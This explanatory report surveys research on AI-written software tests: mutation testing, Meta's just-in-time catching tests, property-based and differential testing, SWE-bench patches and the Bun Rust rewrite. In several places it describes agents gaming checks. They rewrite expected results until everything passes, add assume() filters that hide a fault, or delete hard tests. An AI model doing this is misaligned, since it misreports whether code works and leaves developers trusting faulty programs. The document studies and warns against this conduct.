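More capable models were not less vulnerable. The models that wrote the most fault-finding tests from correct code also wrote the most fault-recording tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models wrote more tests overall, but the correlation between the proportions of each kind of test was still 0.72. A model that is good at working out what code does will also accurately work out what faulty code does, and may take the faults for intended behaviour.

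A specification written before the code is a better source for tests than a description that a model derives from the code, because it can't inherit the code's faults. Liang and colleagues note that a model's description depends on the implementation even if the test writer never sees the code. Zhao and colleagues inspected the descriptions by two of the models and found that 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's preserved the original fault.

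Stronger models do much better when asked to look for a fault. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 173 faulty solutions to competition problems, each of which had passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. It gave the models the problem statement and the faulty program, said the program had a bug, and asked for a test that exposed it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 80% of cases, and the average was 61%. When the models first had to decide whether there was a bug, Opus 4.6 still succeeded in 75%, but the average fell to 50%.

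Here the main difficulty was finding an input that triggered the fault. On average, 86% of the inputs were valid and 64% triggered the fault, while 61% of the tests triggered it and also had the right expected result. So when a model found such an input, it nearly always gave the right expected result too. Competition problems have unusually precise statements, which make the right answer easier to work out, and the instructions also encouraged the models to doubt the code. An agent told only to "add tests" has neither a precise problem statement nor that encouragement.

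Bansal and colleagues did not compare tests written before and after the code, so their results do not settle whether the order still matters for models of this strength. The results make it risky to apply the 14% figure to every current agent. They also suggest that when an agent has already written the code, giving it the specification and asking for an input on which the program is wrong is better than asking it to "add tests".

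### Comparison with tests that people write

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17%).

The comparison favored the model, which could draw on a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, while the developers had written their tests before the bug or independently of it. The collection also tends to leave out bugs that existing tests catch, because those are gone before anybody can add them. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and say that the model's advantage disappears without the extra information. Their results support the narrower use of having a model write a regression test whenever somebody fixes a bug. Reviewers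 would have more to read, because the AI tests averaged 31 lines and the human ones about 10.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) makes a more even comparison between AI-written and human-written tests. The AI tests came from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks of ordinary development. Nobody had asked for tests in 78% of the cases where the agent wrote or edited them. The human tests came from Django and Pandas, two large, mature Python projects.

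For each test, Leith found the change that had introduced it, undid that change's edits to the program, and checked whether the test then failed. The test failed in 96.6% of cases for Claude, 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and checks based on mutation testing, which deliberately adds small faults to the program, gave similar results.

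These figures are impressive for regression testing, but they are consistent with the low detection rates in the other experiments. Suppose `split_bill` used to return an empty list, and an agent replaced it with the faulty one-liner and added the [3, 3, 3] test. Undoing the change would make the test fail, so Leith's method would count the test as effective. The method measures whether a test protects a change from later damage, on the assumption that the change was right.

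Studies of public code find that AI-written tests are better than human ones in some ways and worse in others. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared 179,732 AI-generated test files with 24,941 human ones. The AI tests covered a wider variety of edge cases (0.62 against 0.32 on the study's scale). However, 11.58% of their assertions were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 1.46% of the human ones, and they had a higher rate of flakiness (0.41 against 0.30). A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI tests were slightly longer than human ones, with more assertions and simpler logic. The simpler logic makes them easier to follow, but they can still check for the wrong result.

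### What a pass is worth

A detection rate is more useful when converted into the chance that a program that passed its tests is still faulty. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, 20% of them are faulty, and the correct ones always pass. A suite that detects 14% of faults stops 28 of the 200 faulty programs and lets the other 172 through. With the 800 correct programs, that makes 972 that pass, of which 17.7% are faulty.

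In general, if b is the share of programs that are faulty and d is the share of faults that the tests detect, the share of passing programs that are faulty is

b(1 − d) / (1 − bd).

| Faults detected | Faulty programs that pass, of 200 | Share of passing programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20.0% |
| 14% | 172 | 17.7% |
| 25% | 150 | 15.8% |
| 75% | 50 | 5.9% |
| 92% | 16 | 2.0% |

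Writing the tests from the task description instead of after the code raises the share of faults they detect from 14% to 25%, but lowers the risk that a passing program is faulty by only about two percentage points. Reducing that risk to 2% would require a suite that detects about 92% of faults.

When tests are this weak, the quality of the code before testing matters much more than whether it passes. If only 5% of programs were faulty to begin with, a suite that detected 14% of faults would leave 4.3% of passing programs faulty. Hamidi and colleagues generated 233,300 programs, of which 32% were faulty, but they had deliberately damaged half of the task descriptions. A team that wants to use this formula needs to estimate from its own work what share of programs are faulty before testing.

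The 14% and 25% rates also apply only to harder faults, because Hamidi and colleagues set aside about 59% of their faulty programs as too easy to catch. If tests caught all the easy faults and 14% of the rest, about 8% of passing programs would be faulty instead of 17.7%. The 8% figure is probably too low, since a model that has seen the code can write tests that expect the faulty behavior even when the fault is easy to catch.

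It is also optimistic to assume that correct programs always pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a suite rejects 25% of the faulty programs but also a third of the correct ones, because some of its expected results are wrong. Then 150 faulty programs and about 533 correct ones pass, so 22% of the passing programs are faulty, up from 20% before testing. A pass is evidence that a program is correct only if the suite rejects faulty programs more often than correct ones.

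Somebody has to deal with the failing tests before the change can go ahead. A developer who checks each disputed result against the specification can remove the false alarms and keep the real ones. But if an agent changes the expected results until everything passes, every faulty program gets through, and the share of faulty programs is back at 20% no matter how many tests there are.

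## Measuring a test suite and aiming tests at one change

The chance that a passing program is still faulty depends on how many faults the tests detect, and a team rarely knows that number because it doesn't know which of its programs are faulty. The team can estimate it by adding faults on purpose and counting how many the tests detect. This is called mutation testing, and each copy of the program with an added fault is called a mutant.

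### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing starts from code that passes its tests. The correct `split_bill` shown earlier gives the extra cents to the first diners:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n + (1 if i < total % n else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

A tool first makes the mutants, each with one small edit, typically a swapped arithmetic operator or comparison, or a changed constant. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and otherwise it survives. The table shows five mutants and two tests, `split_bill(9, 3) == [3, 3, 3]` and `split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 3, 3]`.

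| Edit | Effect | 9-cent test | 10-cent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1 if` becomes `0 if` | Nobody pays an extra cent | Misses it | Kills it |
| `//` becomes `/` | Shares can include fractions of a cent | Misses it | Kills it |
| `<` becomes `<=` | One diner too many pays an extra cent | Kills it | Kills it |
| `else 0` becomes `else 1` | Everybody pays an extra cent | Kills it | Kills it |
| `total // n` becomes `abs(total) // n` | None | Misses it | Misses it |

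The last edit removes a minus sign that a valid bill never has, so the function behaves exactly as before. No test with a valid bill can kill such an equivalent mutant, and it has to be set aside before anyone computes the score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants made − equivalent mutants).

The 9-cent test executes every line and kills two of the four remaining mutants, for a score of 50%. Adding the 10-cent test raises the score to 100%. The mutant that drops the extra cent behaves just like the agent's faulty one-liner, so a suite that kills that mutant would have caught the agent's fault.

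Equivalent mutants are hard to set aside because no program can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) use a practical workaround in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They made 60,780 mutants of code touched by 145 pull requests in three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). For each mutant that survived a project's own tests, they gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. If every attempt failed, they dropped the mutant.

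In SciPy, the existing tests killed 59% of the usable mutants, or 78% if the dropped mutants are excluded. The true score is probably between the two, because some of the dropped mutants may be real faults that the model couldn't expose.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that makes relatively few mutants, each aimed at a particular concern such as a privacy leak. It then writes tests to kill the mutants that existing tests miss. A test that kills a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent to the original code, so engineers don't have to check this for the tests they are offered. The system produced 571 tests from 9,095 mutants, and engineers accepted 73% of its tests in trials on Messenger and WhatsApp. ACH also uses a model to detect equivalent mutants. The model alone finds 47% of them, and 79% of the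 mutants it flags are equivalent. Simple preprocessing raises these figures to 96% and 95%, respectively.

Another weakness of mutation testing is that it treats the current code as the standard. A mutant that gives the extra cents to the last diners instead of the first returns [3, 3, 4] for the 10-cent bill. The test above kills it, although the specification allows that answer. A test that checked only the acceptance criteria would correctly let it survive. A surviving mutant can therefore mean either that the tests have a gap or that the specification leaves a choice open, and somebody has to decide which.

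### Whether the scores predict real faults

A high mutation score shows that a test suite detects small artificial faults, which may or may not resemble real ones. In two well-known studies, mostly of human-written tests, much of the apparent link between coverage, mutation scores and fault detection disappeared when the researchers compared suites with the same number of tests.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, revisited those two studies with AI-written tests. They again used 318 Java faults and eleven models, and ran some of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 13 settings. When the models wrote tests from correct code, the settings with higher scores tended to catch more real faults. The correlation with fault detection was 0.86 for both branch coverage and the mutation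 score, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 13 settings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

The correlation depended on how the score was calculated. Some tools divide the number of mutants killed by the number in code the tests executed, so code that a suite never runs doesn't lower its score. Scores calculated this way had a correlation of 0.49, which could be due to chance.

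The link was weak among suites written by the same model. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage barely predicted whether the tests would expose the fault. Mutation testing doesn't apply in that case because it needs tests that pass on the original program, so a tester would first have to throw out every test that had found the fault.

These scores can therefore help a team choose a model to write regression tests. They are a poor guide to whether a particular suite is good enough, and they don't show whether a new change is already wrong.

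A single total also doesn't show where the gaps are. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests that ran covered true-or-false inputs in more than 93% of relevant cases, but empty inputs in only 38.8%, missing ("null") values in 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. Code that runs only after an error scored lowest, at 0.100 out of 1. Tests for simple functions had the same gaps, but smaller.

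A developer will often learn more from the list of surviving mutants than from the score. If the tests still pass after a mutant removes the extra cent, the developer can see which test is missing, which a score of 50% wouldn't show.

### Tests that guard the future and tests that catch a fault now

Suppose the correct `split_bill` is in production, and someone asks an agent to simplify it. The agent submits `[total // n] * n`, which loses the remainder. The version before the change is called its parent, and here only the parent is correct.

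*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* distinguishes two kinds of test. A hardening test passes on the current code and would correctly fail on some later, faulty version. A catching test fails on the change under review. That failure may be a false alarm, so it is only a candidate catch until someone confirms that the code is wrong.

Running a test on both versions shows what the change did to the behaviour it checks:

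| Test | Parent | Change | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(9, 3) == [3, 3, 3]` | Passes | Passes | The change kept this behaviour |
| `split_bill(10, 3) == [3, 3, 3]` | Fails | Passes | The change introduced this behaviour |
| `split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 3, 3]` | Passes | Fails | The change removed this behaviour |
| `split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 4, 4]` | Fails | Fails | The test is wrong, or both versions are |

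Most test generators keep only tests that pass on the new code, which is convenient because a failing test would block the change and is usually wrong anyway. But a test can expose a fault in the new code only by failing on it, so a generator that discards or rewrites every failing test removes all the tests that could have exposed the fault. It would drop the [4, 3, 3] test and keep the one that expects [3, 3, 3]. *Harden and Catch* calls this the "Regression Only Trap". A better model or more tests doesn't help, because the rule for keeping tests causes the problem.

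Charoosaei and colleagues treated their surviving mutants as faulty pull requests that a project had merged. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines, with up to six rounds to make each test pass. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests recorded the fault as correct behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. An ordinary tool would have discarded the tests that exposed the fault, because they were still failing after the last round. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, and the generated test required an ordinary call to raise an error.

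Between 83% and 91% of the tests that recorded a fault still accepted it at the end of the project history that the researchers followed. Nearly all the rest dropped out because somebody had rewritten the code, and hardly any because a generated test had begun to detect the fault. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the percentages may not apply to other teams.

In 99.8% of the cases the researchers could compare, the pull request had introduced the faulty behaviour that the test accepted. This suggests an easy precaution, running each generated test on the parent as well. If a test fails on the parent and passes on the change, the behaviour it checks is new, and a person should check whether anyone asked for it. Tests of a genuine new feature will show the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that the behaviour is faulty.

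Some researchers look for this pattern because it shows that a test exercises the change. In *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation*, Haratian, Akar and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such tests for 353 pull requests to Java libraries. EvoSuite, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, generated at least one for 36% of them. GPT-4o, now long out of date, did so for only 13%, largely because most of its tests didn't compile. But this criterion, like Leith's, treats the new code as correct, so the test that expects [3, 3, 3] would count as a success.

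### Meta's just-in-time catching tests

Meta built a system to find the opposite pattern, tests that pass on the parent and fail on the change. Meta (2026) gives the speed of development with AI agents as the reason. The system writes these "just in time" tests for one submitted change before that change reaches production, and nobody has to maintain them afterwards. There is time to write them while a pull request waits for review. *Harden and Catch* puts the typical wait for a first human response at about eight hours.

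Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how the system works. It runs overnight on the previous day's changes that a risk score has flagged. With the agent's simplified `split_bill`, the steps would go like this:

1. **Infer the intent.** A language model reads the code, title and summary of the change, and describes its purpose: to shorten the function without altering its results.
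2. **List the risks.** The model lists mistakes that somebody might make while attempting this, such as losing the remainder.
3. **Build mutants of the parent.** For each risk, the system edits the old, working version so that it contains that mistake.
4. **Write tests.** The system looks for tests that pass on the parent and fail on a mutant. `sum(split_bill(10, 3)) == 10` is one.
5. **Run the tests on the change.** The agent's shares add up to 9 cents, so the test fails and becomes a candidate catch.
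6. **Filter out false alarms.** Fixed rules and language models judge whether the failure is likely to be a real fault.

Mutants are necessary because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with the change, if anything. Each mutant is a guess at a likely mistake, and a test that detects it may also detect a similar real one. This method can miss a fault that resembles none of the mutants. It also can't check a wholly new feature, because its tests must pass on the parent, which lacks that feature.

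A simpler method, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", ignores the intent. It treats the change itself as a mutant and looks for any test that can tell it from its parent. Becker and colleagues compared both methods with tools that knew nothing about the change, using 22,126 tests in all:

| Method | Tests | Candidate catches | Changes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests left over from hardening | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | Not given |
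| Coverage tool, no added coverage required | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| Coverage tool, added coverage required | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) | Not given |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

The intent-aware method found at least one candidate catch for 7.9% of the changes for which it produced tests, about twice the share for any other method. The news site InfoQ misreported the work under the headline *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026). The fourfold increase is in candidate catches per test, and nearly all candidates were false alarms. The size of the increase also depends on which tools are used for comparison. Together, the two methods that use the change produced candidates from 3.8% of their tests, roughly four times the rate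 of the stricter hardening tools but only about twice that of the coverage tool in its looser form.

### Sorting real faults from false alarms

A change is supposed to alter behaviour, so many of these failures only show that the change worked. Others come from bad tests. Meta's rules mark down a failure if, for example, the test runner broke, a server was down, or the test required a particular number of calls to some function. Other rules mark a failure up, including one that applies when the stated aim was to reorganise the code without changing what it does, but some behaviour changed anyway. The agent's `split_bill` would trigger that rule.

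Several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also act as judges. Each receives the test, its failure, the change and the inferred intent, and rates how likely the change is to have introduced a bug.

Engineers reviewed 600 candidate catches by hand while developing these filters. Discarding the candidates that the model judges scored lowest would cut that work by about 70%. Becker and colleagues also report that the judges identified false alarms with over 98% precision, but they warn against reading much into this because a filter that rejected everything would also score well. They believe the discarded candidates included no real faults, but they don't report measuring this.

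Some caution about the filters is warranted because the rules and the model judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that each detects something different, and note that the filters rated rejected or abandoned changes as more suspicious than accepted ones. That evidence comes mainly from the dodgy-diff tests, since only one of six such comparisons was statistically significant for the intent-aware tests.

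The best evidence comes from the engineers who wrote the changes. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 of them about promising candidate catches. Eight confirmed a real fault, and the team later found that four of these faults would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, two led to extra defensive code, and in the other two cases the engineers abandoned their changes.

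Eight out of 41 is 19.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. In one passage Becker and colleagues give the number of faults as 7, but the 19.5% beside it matches 8. The rate applies only to candidates that people had picked out from changes already flagged as risky, so the rate among all candidate catches must be much lower. The study also has no count of the faults the system missed. Still, preventing four serious failures is worth 33 false alarms if each takes only a few minutes to dismiss.

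Even when the system finds no fault, the computing time can still produce useful tests. In one month, 7,987 of its 8,797 tests passed on the change, and Becker and colleagues suggest keeping such tests for hardening. They are safer for this than tests written from the new code alone, because a test that passes on both the parent and the change can't encode a fault introduced by the change as correct behavior.

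### Asking about behaviour instead of showing a test

The engineers got a short chat message instead of a failing test to debug. The message described what had changed and asked whether they had intended it. For `split_bill`, it might read: "A 10-cent bill for three people used to add up to 10 cents and now adds up to 9. Is that expected?"

Someone who gets a failing test has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it checks, and decide whether the test or the program is at fault. Answering the question avoids most of that work. The author only has to say what they meant to do, which is the one thing the system can't work out reliably, and the change is still fresh in their mind. According to Becker and colleagues, engineers took no more than a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. Only those surprised by the new behaviour needed to look at the test.

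When engineers can dismiss false alarms faster, the team can also ask about less certain candidates, and so find more faults. The time needed depends on the question. An engineer can quickly say whether a value should have gone from true to false, but may need far longer to decide whether some items in a large data structure should have changed order. Meta's rules therefore give a higher score to candidates that an engineer could dismiss easily.

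When a question is easy to dismiss, an engineer in a hurry might dismiss it wrongly. If they reply that the 9-cent total is expected, the study would count a real fault as a false alarm.

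## Testing general properties and comparing versions

A test such as `split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 3, 3]` checks only one bill, and somebody has to supply the exact answer. Two other kinds of test avoid both limits. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, and a differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

### From a rule to a counterexample

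Here is a property-based test for `split_bill`, written with Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(min_value=0), n=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=50))
def test_shares_add_up(total, n):
    assert sum(split_bill(total, n)) == total
```

The `@given` line is the generator. It makes Hypothesis produce bills of 0 cents or more and tables of 1 to 50 diners. The last line states the rule, or property. Hypothesis runs the test on 100 generated inputs unless the developer asks for more.

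Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) state the idea generally in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input to a program f, the claim under test is that pre(x) implies P(x, f(x)) for every x. Here P is the rule that the shares add up to the total. The test checks the claim on a sample of values.

The agent's one-liner, `[total // n] * n`, breaks the rule whenever n does not divide the total. If the generated inputs were spread evenly over a wide range, about nine in ten would expose the bug. The first failure might be a bill of 48,213 cents for 37 diners, which loses two cents. Hypothesis then "shrinks" the failure by searching for simpler inputs that still break the rule. It ends with 1 cent for 2 diners, where the function returns [0, 0], which makes the bug easy for a developer to see.

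This rule alone would accept [5, 3, 2] for a 10-cent bill. Three more assertions cover the remaining acceptance criteria. Together, the assertions check the whole specification without anyone working out the correct split for any bill, and they accept both [4, 3, 3] and [3, 3, 4].

### Finding rules worth testing

Most programs don't come with such a list of rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent common patterns to look for. An invariant is true of every result, like the sum of the shares. In a round trip, decoding an encoded message should give back the original. A metamorphic property relates two runs of a program, as in sin(π − x) = sin(x), and is useful when nobody knows the right answer for either run.

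Code can satisfy a true property and still be faulty. For example, adding n cents to a bill should raise each share by one cent. The faulty `split_bill` satisfies this property because `(total + n) // n` is always one more than `total // n`. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test checks only that a sorting function returns its list in order. A function that drops half the list could pass this test.

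Documentation is the most common source of properties. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the properties that an agent tested came from documentation and 14% from the code. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the source matters, using 25 applications that AI agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent drew up its properties from the requirements before it opened the code, and another had only the code. Of the 169 candidate bugs they found, 70 were found by both agents, 56 only by the one with the requirements and 43 only by the one without them.

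The two agents tended to find different kinds of bug. In a photo-sharing application, the requirements said that following a public account takes effect immediately. But if a user asked to follow a private account that later became public, the request stayed pending however often the user tried again. The agent with only the code missed this bug, but it was better at finding malformed inputs that crashed the program, such as a nonsensical quantity in a shopping cart.

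The requirements also helped when parts of the code were inconsistent. A chat application had two copies of the rule about who may remove a member, and they gave different results for members of equal rank. Both agents noticed the inconsistency, but the agent without the requirements proposed changing the correct copy, which would have made the program worse even though the agent's test would have passed.

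The counts of candidate bugs are less certain than these examples because the same Claude model wrote the tests and judged which failures were real. People checked 25 of the candidates and agreed that all were valid.

### Rules and inputs that mislead

If a property doesn't hold for correct code, testing it raises false alarms. For example, a correct bill-splitting function must break the rule "every diner pays the same" when 3 diners split 10 cents, even though the rule sounds fair. Maaz and colleagues' agent made a similar mistake when it tested whether a date library always put Easter on a Sunday. The library didn't do so for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing. The agent also assumed that a class called `LookupDict` would behave like Python's ordinary dictionaries, because of its name and the class it was based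 on. A maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to behave that way.

The generator can cause false alarms too, for example by including tables with zero diners.

A generator that leaves out valid inputs is more dangerous, because no test fails. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards any input that doesn't meet a condition. Suppose an agent sees the test fail, decides that uneven bills are a special case, and adds `assume(total % n == 0)`. The test will then pass on the faulty one-liner, however many bills it tries. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of cases where an agent's property-based tests had missed a fault. In 31% of them, the test had discarded the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and in another 31% the generator's range was wrong. One fault appeared only when two values were equal, but the test began by assuming that they were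 different.

### How many faults agents find

PBT-Bench measures this skill on 100 problems from 40 Python libraries. Jing and colleagues planted 365 faults that the libraries' own tests miss and random inputs rarely trigger. The agent has to read the documentation, work out what should always be true, and write a generator that produces the rare inputs that trigger the faults. A fault counts as found if at least one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes once that fault alone is removed.

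The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the faults on average. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, found 81.2% when the prompt told it to write property-based tests covering the documentation. With an open-ended request for a failing test, it found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one fault. Most of the improvement came from the instructions to use Hypothesis and test all documented behavior, and hardly any came from advice on which properties to look for. However, the share of faults that Grok 4.1 Fast found fell by eight percentage points with the instructions.

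In the original experiment, eight models each worked with both prompts. Together, these 16 combinations found 99.5% of the faults in at least two of three runs, compared with 86.8% for the best single combination. Much of the gain came from adding Sonnet 4.6's ordinary tests to its property-based tests, which raised the total to 95.1%, so the two kinds of test are worth using together.

A team could not expect 99.5% in practice. It would have to pay for all 16 combinations and sort through all their false alarms, without a list of planted faults to check which failures are real. The benchmark also consists of faults that property-based tests can in principle find, so results on it don't measure what share of all faults these tests would catch. Shukla and colleagues' two methods, using Claude Opus 5, have since beaten the 83% result, finding 88% and 85% of the same faults.

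Nobody knows how many faults real software contains, so researchers count how many bug reports are correct. Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 popular Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at an average of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to a maintainer. The 50 came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score under a later ranking, 18 were valid. The researchers submitted five bugs, including one that made the numerical library NumPy return negative samples from a distribution that has no negative values, and maintainers merged three patches.

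Naziri and colleagues took the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, beyond Python libraries. They tested ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers, and the remote-login software OpenSSH. In October 2026 they reported these results:

| Outcome | Bug reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and new | 65, of which 23 are fixed |
| Confirmed, but already reported by somebody else | 44 |
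| Awaiting an answer | 68 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Total | 180 |

The 44 duplicates are also good evidence. The researchers counted a duplicate only if the earlier report appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered it.

Only three of 180 reports were rejected, but an AI agent had already discarded the likely false alarms, and the researchers had then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. Of 30 raw failures they took from a separate run, only 9 were real. A team that connects such an agent directly to its bug tracker should expect the share of real bugs to be closer to 9 in 30.

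Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The rest concerned wrong results, which an implicit oracle would miss. In the ArangoDB database, for example, replacing text within an empty string returned a missing value instead of an empty string. The agent's test compared the database's output with that of Python's replacement function. The developers merged a fix the day after confirming the bug.

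### Comparing two versions

That ArangoDB test was a differential test, since its expected results came from another program. The comparison can also be with an earlier version of the same program. If the correct `split_bill` is already in production under the name `old_split_bill`, a developer can keep the generator from before and replace the rule with this one:

```python
    assert split_bill(total, n) == old_split_bill(total, n)
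```

Nobody has to think of a property, and the test can detect changes that no one would have thought to check for. Like the first test, it fails on the agent's one-liner when the input is 1 cent and 2 diners.

*DeepDiff* (2026), a study of security patches, reports that running patched programs on harmless inputs identified 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing how the patched and unpatched programs behaved on the same kind of input identified 64%.

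This method can flag differences that are not errors. If an agent rewrites `split_bill` so that the last diners pay the extra cents, the test fails because [3, 3, 4] differs from [4, 3, 3], although both meet the specification. The developer can ignore the order by comparing `sorted` copies of the two lists. This works for our restaurant, but it would miss an error if the specification required the first diner to pay the extra, so the developer needs the specification even to decide how to compare the results.

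Like a test recorded from existing code, a differential test can't detect a fault that both versions share. A vote among several AI-written versions has the same weakness.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, recommends recording "behaves differently" and "is wrong" as separate findings. A difference in behavior is strong evidence of a fault only if the input is valid and the requirement specifies what should happen.

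### Patches that pass the tests but differ from the real fix

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used differential testing to examine 877 patches that were written by three tools and had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The reference for each patch was the fix that the project's developers had made for the same issue.

Wang and colleagues first ran all of the projects' existing test files, whereas SWE-bench runs only those that the developers edited as part of their fix. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed.

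PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests.

To find out how many of the 260 were wrong, the researchers inspected 77 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
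| Wrong | 22 |
| Right | 4 |
| Undecided | 51 |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This allowed ordinary points, but also points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

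In most of the undecided cases, the issue did not describe the intended behavior in enough detail. One issue was about the plotting library Matplotlib crashing when it saved certain figures. The tool's patch and the developers' fix both stopped the crash. However, only the developers' fix let the program still reach a saved figure's drawing surface after reloading the figure, and nobody had written down whether it should be able to.

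These numbers narrow the range of possible error rates but don't give a single one. The 68 patches that failed the developers' tests and the 11 wrong ones that only PatchDiff exposed make 79 patches known to be wrong, or 9% of the 877. Wang and colleagues estimate 11% by assuming that the other differing patches are wrong as often as the 77 they inspected. That estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

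The true rate may be nearer the low end, because many of the undecided differences could be harmless. However, testing can prove a patch wrong but not correct, so the 22-to-4 split is weak evidence of how the undecided cases would turn out. The true rate could also be above 31%, because PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and may have missed faults in the patches that seemed to match the reference.

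The study therefore shows that a patch can pass SWE-bench's tests and still be wrong, but it does not show that 29.6% of the patches were wrong. The figures come from three tools on particular projects, so they may not match the error rate of a team's own agents.

The inspection suggests that a patch deserves a closer look when it does more than the issue asked for. Among the 77 patches, 21 behaved differently from the developers' fix because they changed something it had left alone, and only 4 because they left out a change. The extra changes caused 8 of the 22 definite errors.

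### A million checks for a new version of Bun

A team fixing a bug has no corrected version of the program to compare its patch with. But when a team moves a program to another programming language, it can compare nearly all of the new version's behavior with the old version's, because the two should behave the same.

Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so Sumner has a reason to make the project look good, but he writes frankly about what went wrong.

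Bun's existing test suite made the project possible. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The suite worked as a stored differential test, comparing the new program's results with those the old one was known to produce, without running the two side by side. Two reviewing agents also compared each translated file with the original.

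At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did, and by May 14 the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and checked that they were running before merging the new version. An agent told to make a million checks pass could do so by removing the difficult ones.

Nineteen known faults still got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner explains four of them:

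| What went wrong in the Rust version | What a test would have needed to expose it |
|---|---|
| The version for users skipped a step that the version for developers carried out, which broke live updating of some web pages | The version for users, and a page that changed while it ran |
| Reading certain text crashed the program if the text had an odd number of bytes | Text in the UTF-16 format with a stray byte at the end |
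| A temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000 | A very large project |
| A package called `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr` | A package name displayed as a link |

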